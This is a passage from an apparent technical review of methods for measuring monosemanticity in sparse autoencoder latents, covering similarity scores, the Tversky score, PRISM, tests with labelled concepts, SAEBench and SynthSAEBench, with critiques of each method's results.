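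### What counts as alike

The main objection to the score is that the encoder determines what counts as one concept. Suppose another unit detects round shapes, with activations of 1 on the orange, 0.8 on the clock and 0.2 on the banana. This unit has as simple a description as the fruit unit, but with the same similarities as before, it scores 0.20 and the fruit unit scores 0.51. If the encoder grouped images by shape instead, with a similarity of 0.7 between the orange and the clock and 0.1 for the other pairs, the two units would swap scores even though neither had changed.

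The score also underrates latents for general concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with five nested groups of latents sized to match levels of biological classification. The average score rose from 0.06 for the first group to 0.24 for the last, where the latents were more specialised. A latent for all birds can be just as monosemantic as one for toucans, but it scores lower because its images vary more. The score therefore penalises the general latents that Matryoshka training is meant to preserve.

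Different similarity functions favour different SAEs. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) scored latents from models that represent places on Earth, once by how alike images of the places looked and once by how close together the places were. Models trained on evenly spread locations and tested on satellite images had higher visual scores, while tests on ordinary photographs gave higher geographic scores. Both definitions of similarity are reasonable for a map, and neither is the correct one in general.

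Some researchers measure the similarity of images with the encoder whose activations the SAE was trained on, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does. They can defend this choice because it reflects what the model itself represents as similar. But a latent fires on vectors that point partly along its encoder direction, so the images that activate it are likely to be somewhat similar in that space whether or not they share a concept. In the DUNE experiments, switching from the model's own space to a separate model reversed the ranking of two methods.

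Encoders can also give misleading similarity scores. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) constructs images with almost no visible content that OpenCLIP and DINOv3 place close to a chosen target. But these images are artificial, and according to the paper, similarity is often a useful guide for natural images, so the result gives little reason to doubt scores computed on ordinary photographs.

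Part of the objection is that encoders give different similarity scores to unrelated images. A simple correction is to subtract this background from a unit's score and divide by the largest possible gain over it. For the SAE four times as wide as CLIP's last layer, the average score is 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. With the neurons' average score as the background, these become 0.22 and 0.27. The correction makes the two encoders' scores much more comparable, but it does not help the round-shape unit, because the encoder still gives its images no more similarity than unrelated ones.

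Using several encoders would help more, since a unit that scores well with at least one of them has inputs that are alike in some respect. With enough encoders, though, almost any set of images will score well with one of them, so the researcher would have to check how often random sets of images score equally well.

### The Tversky score

Another reply is to do without a separate encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) compare images by which of the SAE's latents each one activates. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features.

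A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. Let B be the set of latents active on one image and B′ the set active on another. Their similarity is

|B ∩ B′| / (|B ∩ B′| + α|B \ B′| + β|B′ \ B|)

The first term counts the latents active on both images, and the other two count those active on only one. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so the formula gives the number of shared latents divided by the number active on at least one of the images. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

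Suppose the orange activates latents for "fruit", "food" and "round", the banana activates "fruit", "food" and "curved", and the clock activates "round" and "numerals". The "fruit" latent fires on the orange and the banana, which share two of their four latents, so it scores 0.5. The "round" latent fires on the orange and the clock, which share one of their four, so it scores 0.25. The shape detector again scores lower, this time because round things have little else in common. Filus and Pokuciński expect a monosemantic latent to fire in consistent contexts, as a latent for wings might fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers. This expectation is plausible for many objects in photographs but less so for colours, textures and shapes.

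They trained 54 SAEs on three vision models, using TopK and BatchTopK with 10, 32 or 64 active latents per image and three widths. They also computed the MonoSemanticity score, using each vision model as the encoder for its own SAEs. The average similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, and the MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order. The Tversky scores differed much less between models.

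For individual latents, the two scores usually agreed well in DINOv3, with a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. In CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement to CLIP's high background similarity, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because with the same encoder the correlation was at most 0.54 in SAEs with 10 active latents and at least 0.78 in those with 64. A constant background would also not change how latents rank within an SAE.

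Filus and Pokuciński also followed both scores through 25 passes over the training data. In DINOv3, both scores generally rose at first, then fell and settled. In BLIP2, the Tversky score declined without an initial rise. TopK SAEs with 10 active latents had clearly higher Tversky scores throughout training than those with 32 or 64. The scores of the BatchTopK SAEs ended lower and closer together. Comparing two SAEs at different stages of training could therefore be misleading.

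It is less clear that these changes reflect monosemanticity. The latent being scored is always active on both images, so no pair can have a similarity of zero. If each image activates 10 latents and two images share only that one, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents it is 1/127, or less than 0.01. Sparser SAEs have a higher minimum similarity, which may account for part of their advantage.

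The most practical test was whether SAEs with higher average scores allow more precise interventions. Filus and Pokuciński trained a probe to recognise 100 kinds of object from each SAE's latents. They set the latents that mattered most for one kind to zero and measured how much the probe's accuracy on that kind fell. For each model, the table gives the correlation between average score and this drop in accuracy across the 18 SAEs.

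| Model | Latents removed | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score does better in CLIP and worse in the other two. But the SAEs differ in sparsity, and those with fewer active latents tended to have higher Tversky scores and larger drops when few latents were removed. Removing one latent does more damage when an image activates only 10. A comparison at fixed sparsity would show whether the scores provide any information beyond L0.

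Avoiding an encoder also makes the score depend on the rest of the SAE. If the "food" latent splits into "citrus" and "tropical fruit", the orange and the banana now share one latent out of five, so the score of the "fruit" latent falls from 0.5 to 0.2 even though that latent has not changed. Conversely, an SAE in which the same ten latents fired on every image would get a perfect score for all ten, although they would not distinguish any image from another. Filus and Pokuciński suggest guarding against such cases by checking how much the vision model's own vectors vary among the images that activate a latent. That check is reasonable, but it brings back the dependence on an embedding space that the score was designed to avoid.

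### Comparing descriptions

Similarity scores are harder to apply to text because a language-model unit often responds to one token in a long passage. Paulo and Belrose tried a version for text, but it agreed only moderately with human judgements. They suspect this is because their embedding model represented the whole passage instead of the token that activated the latent.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRISM, which compares descriptions of the inputs instead. For each unit, PRISM takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation and sorts them into five clusters using a text-embedding model. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating passages, with the important tokens marked. The score is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the five descriptions, so a low score indicates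 polysemanticity.

A single description can miss some of what a neuron responds to. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. PRISM also gives each cluster equal weight, whatever its size. If four of five descriptions match and the fifth does not, four of the ten pairs are dissimilar, even if the fifth description's cluster holds only 2% of the passages. A rare second concept therefore affects PRISM's score much more than it affects the mean distance between neuron embeddings, provided that the clustering separates it.

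In principle, descriptions could also solve the shape detector problem, since a language model can recognise "round things" as one concept. But PRISM describes each cluster separately. If the embedding model puts oranges in one cluster and clocks in another, the descriptions may be "fruit" and "timepieces", which would make the unit look polysemantic.

Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 units in each of four models. Descriptions of the same unit were most alike for SAE latents from Gemma Scope, while for Llama 3.1 8B neurons they were often barely more alike than descriptions drawn at random from other units. To test whether the descriptions were accurate, the researchers had Gemini write new texts for each one and measured how often a unit's average activation was higher on these than on unrelated text.

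| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Guessing would normally score 0.5, so the latents that looked most monosemantic had the least accurate descriptions. Five descriptions can easily resemble one another and all be wrong. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than latents. But their formula, as printed, counts a tie as a failure, so a sparse latent that doesn't activate on either text would score 0 instead of 0.5. This makes the comparison unfair to latents and could explain why their average is below chance.

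The only human check of the polysemanticity score covered six units. For each unit, one co-author described the clusters without seeing Gemini's descriptions and rated how varied the concepts were. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's scores, but six units are too few to show how well the score would rank whole SAEs.

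## What do tests with labelled concepts show?

With similarity scores and autointerp, researchers start from a unit and examine what it responds to. They can also start from text that people have labelled with concepts and see which units respond to each label. This requires no embedding model or judge. It can also show that a concept has no latent of its own, which a score based on one latent's inputs cannot do.

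### Units shared between concepts

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with the models they were trained on. Its five datasets have labels for parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and the subject categories of DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Most of the results concern Gemma 2 2B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. The "neurons" in the comparison are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer.

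For each concept, the researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They measured overlap by dividing the number of units that appeared on every list by the number that appeared on at least one. For the four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for the coordinates and 18% for an SAE with 16,000 latents. An SAE with 65,000 latents had less overlap than the narrower one on all five datasets.

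Chance explains little of the 38%, since two random lists of 80 from Gemma's 2,304 coordinates would share only about three. A more likely explanation is that some coordinates are large on every input. A coordinate that is normally 50 and rises to 60 on nouns could appear on all four lists, even though only nouns change it. Subtracting each unit's overall average before ranking would have avoided this.

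### The separability score

Fereidouni and colleagues also consider overlap too crude, because a unit may respond to several concepts at clearly different strengths. They therefore compare the whole distribution of a unit's activations on each concept, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

S = √(JSD / log₂ k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution of activations on inputs with concept i, M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a value is. If the concepts are equally common, the divergence is the average information that one activation gives about which concept is present. The separability score S is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Averaging S over all units gives a score for the layer or SAE.

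Suppose a unit is either high or low, and it is high on 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles. Over both topics it is high half the time, so H(M) is 1 bit. Each topic's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits and the score, which is its square root, is 0.73. If the unit were high on 60% of sports articles and 40% of business articles, the divergence would be only 0.03 bits, but the score would still be 0.17.

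These are the average scores on Gemma.

| Dataset (number of concepts) | Coordinates | 16k, L0 285 | 16k, L0 116 | 65k, L0 197 | 65k, L0 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| News topics (4) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| DBpedia (14) | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

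Every SAE scores higher than the coordinates, as does an SAE for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The main comparison of widths uses the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 and the 65k SAE with an L0 of 93, so the wider SAE is also sparser. Sparsity seems to matter at least as much as width, since the sparser 16k SAE scores higher than the denser 65k one on three of the five datasets.

Separability also differs slightly from monosemanticity. The formula gives these scores for four concepts when not firing counts as an activation of 0.

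| Behaviour of the unit | Score |
|---|---|
| Fires equally on all four concepts | 0 |
| Always fires on one concept, never on the others | 0.64 |
| Always fires equally on two concepts, never on the others | 0.71 |
| Fires on all four, at a different strength for each | 1 |

The unit that fires on one concept scores lower than the one that fires on two. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this by giving a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from a single concept. But a latent that fires on only a handful of inputs may meet this condition by chance. Wide, sparse SAEs have many such latents. If 39% of the wide SAE's latents fired on only one part of speech, and the others were no more separable than the coordinates, the average would already be 0.60. Fereidouni and colleagues do not report how many latents received a score of 1 this way.

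### Removing a concept

The intervention experiments are a better test of whether separability is useful. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the model fail to recognise one concept, such as sports news, while still recognising the others. They measured selectivity as the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the others.

The simplest intervention sets all the strongly active units for a concept to zero. The paper's own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, instead estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation by that proportion. In the example with two topics, a high activation is nine times as likely on sports as on business. To remove sports, the method would therefore cut high activations by 90% and low ones by 10%. Selectivity with this method, in percentage points, was as follows:

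| Dataset | Coordinates | 16k, L0 116 | 65k, L0 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 | 21.6 | 30.2 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 58.2 | 60.1 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 26.5 | 23.1 |
| DBpedia | 11.3 | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| Named entities | 7.9 | 37.7 | 50.7 |

Setting units to zero worked much less well. For parts of speech in the 65k SAE, it lowered accuracy by 68 points on both the target and the others, so it was not selective.

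Across both models, the separability score had a correlation of 0.77 with the average selectivity of four methods that partially reduce activations. Much of this correlation could come from the large gap between raw coordinates and SAEs. In the published figures for Gemma, the SAE had both a higher score and a higher average selectivity than the coordinates in all 20 comparisons. Between two SAEs, the one with the higher score was also more selective in 21 of 30 comparisons, compared with 15 expected by chance. For parts of speech, the SAE with the lowest score was the most selective. The separability score is therefore much more reliable for comparing an SAE with raw coordinates than for comparing two SAEs.

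On Gemma, applying the new method to the 65k SAE usually harmed general text prediction less than applying it to the coordinates, but on DeepSeek it did far more harm. For news topics there, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 4.24 with the SAE and by 0.18 with the coordinates.

### One latent for one concept

A latent can separate two concepts well even if neither concept has a reliable latent of its own. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, test for this with their Feature Monosemanticity Score. They train a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about latents, to tell text that contains a concept from text that does not. The score has three parts:

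- Capacity is the accuracy a₀ of the single best latent.
- Local disentanglement is 2(a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after the first is removed. It is 1 if the first latent is perfect and the others are no better than guessing.
- Global disentanglement is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from letting the tree use additional latents.

The final score is capacity multiplied by the average of the other two parts. The first part resembles sparse probing, which also looks for a concept in a small number of latents. The labelled concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as telephone numbers.

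Härle and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with a guided one, both using activations from Llama 3 8B. In the guided SAE, training assigns a latent to each labelled concept and pushes that latent towards 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

| SAE | Capacity | Local | Global | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Guided | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

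In the ordinary SAE, removing the best latent barely mattered because another was almost as good. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's best latent. This is good evidence that the ordinary SAE spread these concepts over many latents.

The final score is harder to interpret than its parts. If no latent carries any information about a concept, capacity is 0.5, local disentanglement is 0 and global disentanglement is 1, since additional latents do not help. The score is then 0.25, nearly as high as the ordinary SAE's. Monosemantic latents can also score low if each covers only part of a concept. Suppose half of all toxic texts contain insults, the other half contain profanity, and each kind has a perfect latent. The best latent alone is 75% accurate on a balanced test. Removing it does not change the accuracy, because the other latent is equally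 good, and adding the second latent raises accuracy to 100%. The resulting score is 0.28.

Part of the guided SAE's advantage comes from training on the labels that define the test. The ordinary SAE was also unusual, with 2,048 latents active at once and training data from the three concept datasets instead of general text. A public SAE trained on general text without labels did better than the guided SAE on toxicity (0.42 against 0.37), but worse on Shakespearean style (0.37 against 0.57) and private information (0.24 against 0.62).

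Guidance also helped less than the scores suggest when Härle and colleagues used both SAEs to change the model's output, for example to make it less toxic. Their success rates combined a measure of the intended change with a rating of the text's quality, and were 2 to 8 percentage points higher for the guided SAE than for the ordinary one.

### Two meanings of one word

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on words with more than one meaning, such as "space", which can mean the place where astronauts go or a gap between teeth. The test, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings. The test checks whether the same latent is the most active on the word in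 both sentences. A good SAE should use the same latent for the same meaning and different latents for different meanings.

For a public SAE trained on GPT-2 small, the published rates imply approximately these counts.

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest latent | 523 (true positives) | 345 (false positives) |
| Different strongest latents | 33 (false negatives) | 211 (true negatives) |

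Recall, the share of same-meaning pairs with the same strongest latent, is 94%. Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different strongest latents, is only 38%. The strongest latent therefore often seems to represent the word rather than its meaning. Overall accuracy is 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

SAEs do separate the meanings of some words. In an SAE that Minegishi and colleagues trained themselves, the strongest latent for "space" in the astronaut sentence made the model more likely to produce words such as "flight" and "gravity". When "space" meant the gap between teeth, the strongest latent made "layout", "occupied" and "vacated" more likely.

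Accuracy generally rose with SAE width. In the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, it rose from 60% for an SAE 8 times as wide as the layer to 67% for one 64 times as wide, then fell to 66% at 128 times. In the sixth layer, accuracy was still rising at 128 times.

The TopK and JumpReLU activation functions improve reconstruction at a given L0, but both had lower F1 scores than an ordinary ReLU in the fourth layer. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving the reconstruction-sparsity frontier does not necessarily help an SAE separate meanings.

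| Activation function | L0 | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| JumpReLU, higher initial threshold | 729 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| JumpReLU, lower initial threshold | 831 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 383 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| TopK, k = 192 | 190 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The conclusion is plausible because reconstruction can reward mixing, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The SAEs were not compared at equal sparsity. Their L0 values differ greatly, and both JumpReLU versions are denser than the ReLU one. All of them are very dense because the layer has only 768 dimensions.

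F1 is also a poor summary here. An SAE that used one latent per word, regardless of the word's meaning, would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. JumpReLU's results are close to this, so it probably did fail to separate the meanings. TopK with k = 384 has a slightly lower F1 score, but its precision of 0.69 implies an accuracy of about 67%, well above chance. It separates many meanings but too often uses different latents for the same meaning.

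Deeper layers appeared to separate meanings better. Specificity increased from about the sixth layer on, even though reconstruction error and L0 also increased. But an SAE whose strongest latent was random would have a specificity of almost 1, since two random choices among thousands of latents would rarely match. Minegishi and colleagues therefore warn against relying on specificity alone. The same problem affects their finding that SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between words, separate meanings better. Those SAEs had higher specificity but a lower F1 score.

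Public SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B scored near chance, at 51% and 52%. They may still separate the meanings, because the test uses only the strongest latent. If a latent for something unrelated is strongest in both sentences, the pair counts as having the same latent even if weaker latents distinguish the meanings. The researchers suggest a score based on all active latents, which would avoid this problem.

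### What the three tests establish together

All three tests suggest that the latents of ordinary SAEs do not match people's concepts one to one. Some latents are among the most active for every part of speech, many concepts are spread over dozens of latents, and one latent often covers two meanings of a word. The tests do not yet give a consistent ranking of SAEs because no two of the studies scored the same one, and there is reason to expect their rankings to differ. If a wider SAE splits "toxic" into "insults" and "profanity", each new latent is more likely to fire on only one label, which raises its separability score. The split also lowers the Feature Monosemanticity Score because neither latent covers the whole concept.

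Which result is right depends on whether "toxic" is one concept. Härle and colleagues acknowledge that a latent can be monosemantic under one definition of a concept and polysemantic under another. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats feature splitting and hierarchies of concepts as relations between sets of inputs. On that view, a latent and a label may differ only because one's set of inputs contains the other's.

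Labels that are too coarse hide polysemanticity. A latent that fires on "dog" and "tax" gets a perfect separability score on parts of speech, because both words are nouns. If the labels are too fine, a latent for one broad concept looks polysemantic. DBpedia has separate categories for artists, athletes and politicians, so a latent for people in general would seem to mix three concepts. With labels at several levels, a researcher could check whether a latent matches a broader category before calling it polysemantic.

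A latent can also predict a label without representing the labelled concept. Härle and colleagues found that their guided SAE's third-best latent for Shakespearean style fires on words like "shall". It can therefore recognise many of the Shakespearean sentences, but it would presumably also fire on "shall" in a modern contract.

A more basic limitation is that these tests miss concepts that have no labels. If a latent fires on both sports news and computer code, a dataset of news articles will reveal only its response to sports. An SAE may have 65,000 latents, while the largest set of labels in these studies has 24 concepts. Filus and Pokuciński consider the need for labels the main weakness of both the separability score and the Feature Monosemanticity Score. Labelled tests are more useful for checking whether an SAE has captured a particular concept than for showing that its latents are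 monosemantic in general.

### Comparing neurons and latents fairly

Only one of the three studies, by Fereidouni and colleagues, scores the model's individual units as well as latents, and several of its choices favour the latents. It gives a score of 1 to any latent or unit that is active on only one concept, but this rule can never help the units, because they are active on every input. The study also ranks its lists of strongly active latents and units by average activation, so the lists miss any unit that represents a concept by becoming strongly negative.

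A unit that takes both positive and negative values can look polysemantic when an SAE's latents would not, because the latents cannot be negative. Suppose a coordinate is +1 on French text, −1 on computer code and 0 otherwise. It responds to two unrelated concepts. An SAE would need two latents to carry the same information, and both would count as monosemantic. Splitting the coordinate by sign would give the same two units without any training.

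*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes this correction for neurons in MLPs, the parts of a language model that contain neurons in the strict sense. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can have either sign. Two nearly perpendicular input directions produce the strong positive and strong negative activations, so the paper treats each neuron as two units. It then keeps only the k strongest units on each input, so that neurons are as sparse as the transcoder's units. After these changes, it finds that many transcoder units are "neurons in disguise".

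The choice of neurons matters too. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) notes that residual-stream coordinates lack the separate nonlinearity that gives MLP neurons their special axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of units that account for a particular behaviour of the model. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of the coordinates of the MLP's output, and much closer in size to those made of SAE latents.

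A fair test would use MLP neurons, split them by sign, subtract their usual activation, and compare them with latents at the same L0 under the same scoring rule. The intervention results depend less on these choices because they measure a change in the model's behaviour, and on Gemma they favour SAEs. Their baseline is still the residual stream's coordinates, though, so they show that latents are better than those coordinates for removing a concept, but not whether latents are better than neurons.

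## What do the standard benchmarks measure, and can their scores be trusted?

*SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, applies the same eight evaluations to more than 200 SAEs so that their designs can be compared fairly. It has become the usual benchmark for new designs, but its scores are less reliable than many researchers had assumed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends dropping two of the eight evaluations and finds that most of the others do poorly at distinguishing similar SAEs.

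### The eight evaluations

Karvonen and colleagues want an SAE to reconstruct activations well, have latents that people can understand, give recognisable concepts their own latents, and keep independent concepts apart. They doubt that any single metric can measure all four.

| Evaluation | What happens to the latents | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The reconstruction replaces the original activation | The model predicts text almost as well as before |
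| Autointerp | A language model describes latents and predicts when they fire | The predictions are right |
| Sparse probing | A classifier reads a concept from one, two or five latents | The classifier is accurate |
| Absorption | A probe shows which latents carry a word's first letter | The letter's own latents carry it |
| Unlearning | Latents for dangerous biology take negative values | The model fails biology questions but not others |
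| Spurious correlation removal | Latents for a misleading cue go to zero | A biased probe becomes more accurate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Latents for one class go to zero | Only that class's probe gets worse |
| RAVEL | Some latents take the values they have for another word | One fact changes and related facts stay the same |

Autointerp is the only neuron-level measure of the eight evaluations. In this version of the detection test, GPT-4o mini describes 1,000 randomly chosen latents and then predicts which texts activate them. All the other evaluations except loss recovered depend on labelled concepts.

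### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether a known concept has a latent of its own. It covers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a doctor. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the SAE on 4,000 texts and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text.
2. Select the latent whose average differs most between "yes" texts and "no" texts.
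3. Train a simple classifier to answer the question from that latent alone.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

Researchers can also use the best two or five latents. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the best single coordinate of the residual stream gave an average accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did clearly better. But the SAEs' scores were close together, so the test did little to distinguish designs, widths or levels of sparsity. SAEBench now includes a larger version of this test, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier more carefully.

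### Removing a concept

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test whether deleting a few latents deletes one concept and nothing else. Both subtract the contributions of a chosen set of latents L from the activation vector x:

x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents in L

Here zᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The SAE's reconstruction error stays in x′, so any change in the result comes from the chosen latents.

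SCR starts with a biased probe. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe learns to rely partly on gender. They then train another probe to recognise gender, find the latents that contribute most to it, and remove those latents. Finally, they test the biased probe on balanced texts that include female professors and male nurses. The score is the share of lost accuracy that the removal restores:

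SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (fair accuracy − biased accuracy)

"Fair accuracy" is the accuracy of a probe that learned the professions without the misleading cue. Suppose this is 95%, and the biased probe gets 70%. If removing 20 latents raises the biased probe to 80%, the score is 10/25, or 0.4. An SAE will score badly if it spreads gender over hundreds of latents, because removing 20 of them leaves most of the bias in place. It will also score badly if its gender latents carry information about professions, because removing them takes away information the probe uses to identify professions.

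For TPP, which doesn't need a misleading cue, the researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, and remove the latents that matter most to one probe. The result for that class is the fall in its probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the others, and the TPP score is the average result across all classes. If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 3, the result for dentists is 0.17.

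### Changing one fact

RAVEL tests the model's own answers instead of a probe's. Gemma correctly completes sentences about which country Paris is in and which language people speak there. The researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, replace some of Paris's latent activations with Tokyo's, decode the result and put it back into the model. If the SAE has separate latents for country and language, the model should complete the country sentence with "Japan" but still complete the language sentence with "French". A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects the latents to replace.

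The cause score measures how often the intended answer changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other answers stay the same. RAVEL's main score is their average. An intervention that had no effect would get about 0.5, with 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method that learns its own directions instead of using an SAE's latents. For a public Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin measured 0.68 for cause and 0.74 for isolation. The average, 0.71, is a little over halfway between 0.5 and the best result, 0.87.

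### Results for more than 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained all of them on the same data in the same order. Most of their main results are for the SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight evaluations when L0 was between 40 and 200, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than the other SAEs. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, their advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model of that size doesn't represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work.

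The original ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, and every other design beat it on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. But wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best on sparse probing with one latent. Several newer designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on the other evaluations.

Making SAEs wider generally improved reconstruction and raised the autointerp score, a neuron-level measure, but the SAEs became worse at keeping a concept in a few latents. Absorption got worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and most other designs also did worse on SCR. Feature splitting and absorption are more likely causes of the lower SCR scores than the fact that removing 20 latents takes out a smaller share of a wide SAE. When Karvonen and colleagues removed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, most designs still did worse at greater width.

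Some results gave early reasons to doubt the scores. SCR and TPP are meant to measure nearly the same thing, but SCR was usually highest at an L0 between 20 and 200, while TPP tended to be highest above 400. TPP was also higher for SAEs trained on a language model with random weights than for SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

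A preliminary version of *SAEBench* from December 2024 reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved its training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers believe the earlier ReLU SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead. If so, an SAE can get a good absorption score by failing to learn.

### SynthSAEBench

None of the eight evaluations compares latents with the model's true features, which nobody knows. Some earlier studies used models that play chess or Othello, where the position on the board supplies known features, but those tests don't work for language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 features that they define themselves. Each feature is a direction vᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions, and each activation vector is a sum

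x = Σ cᵢvᵢ + b

where cᵢ is the strength of feature i, or 0 if it is absent, and b is a constant vector.

Toy experiments with a handful of independent features are a poor guide to language models, so the researchers added several complications. Some features are hundreds of times as common as others, and an average vector contains 34 features. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent. A parent has up to four children, only one of which can be present at a time. There are also random correlations between features. The features' directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour. The researchers estimate that Gemma 2 2B would have a similar overlap if it stored a billion features.

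The standard test uses an SAE with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models are presumably too narrow as well. Two scores compare the SAE with the ground truth.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) evaluates the decoder by pairing each latent with a different feature to maximise total cosine similarity, then averaging the similarity over the pairs. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 with two features, and latent B has 0.8 and 0.2. Both mainly represent the first feature, but only one can be paired with it. The best pairing matches A with the first feature and B with the second, giving an MCC of 0.55. The MCC therefore penalises duplication, unlike the polysemanticity score P.

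The F1 score measures how well each latent's firing predicts the presence of the feature it most resembles. Absorption lowers the score by reducing recall.

No design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly but had the highest MCC and the highest F1, which peaked at about 0.88. Probes trained on labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract. Allowing more latents to fire improved recall but reduced precision.

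Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1, the opposite pattern from Matryoshka SAEs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained even more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The SAEs seem to exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

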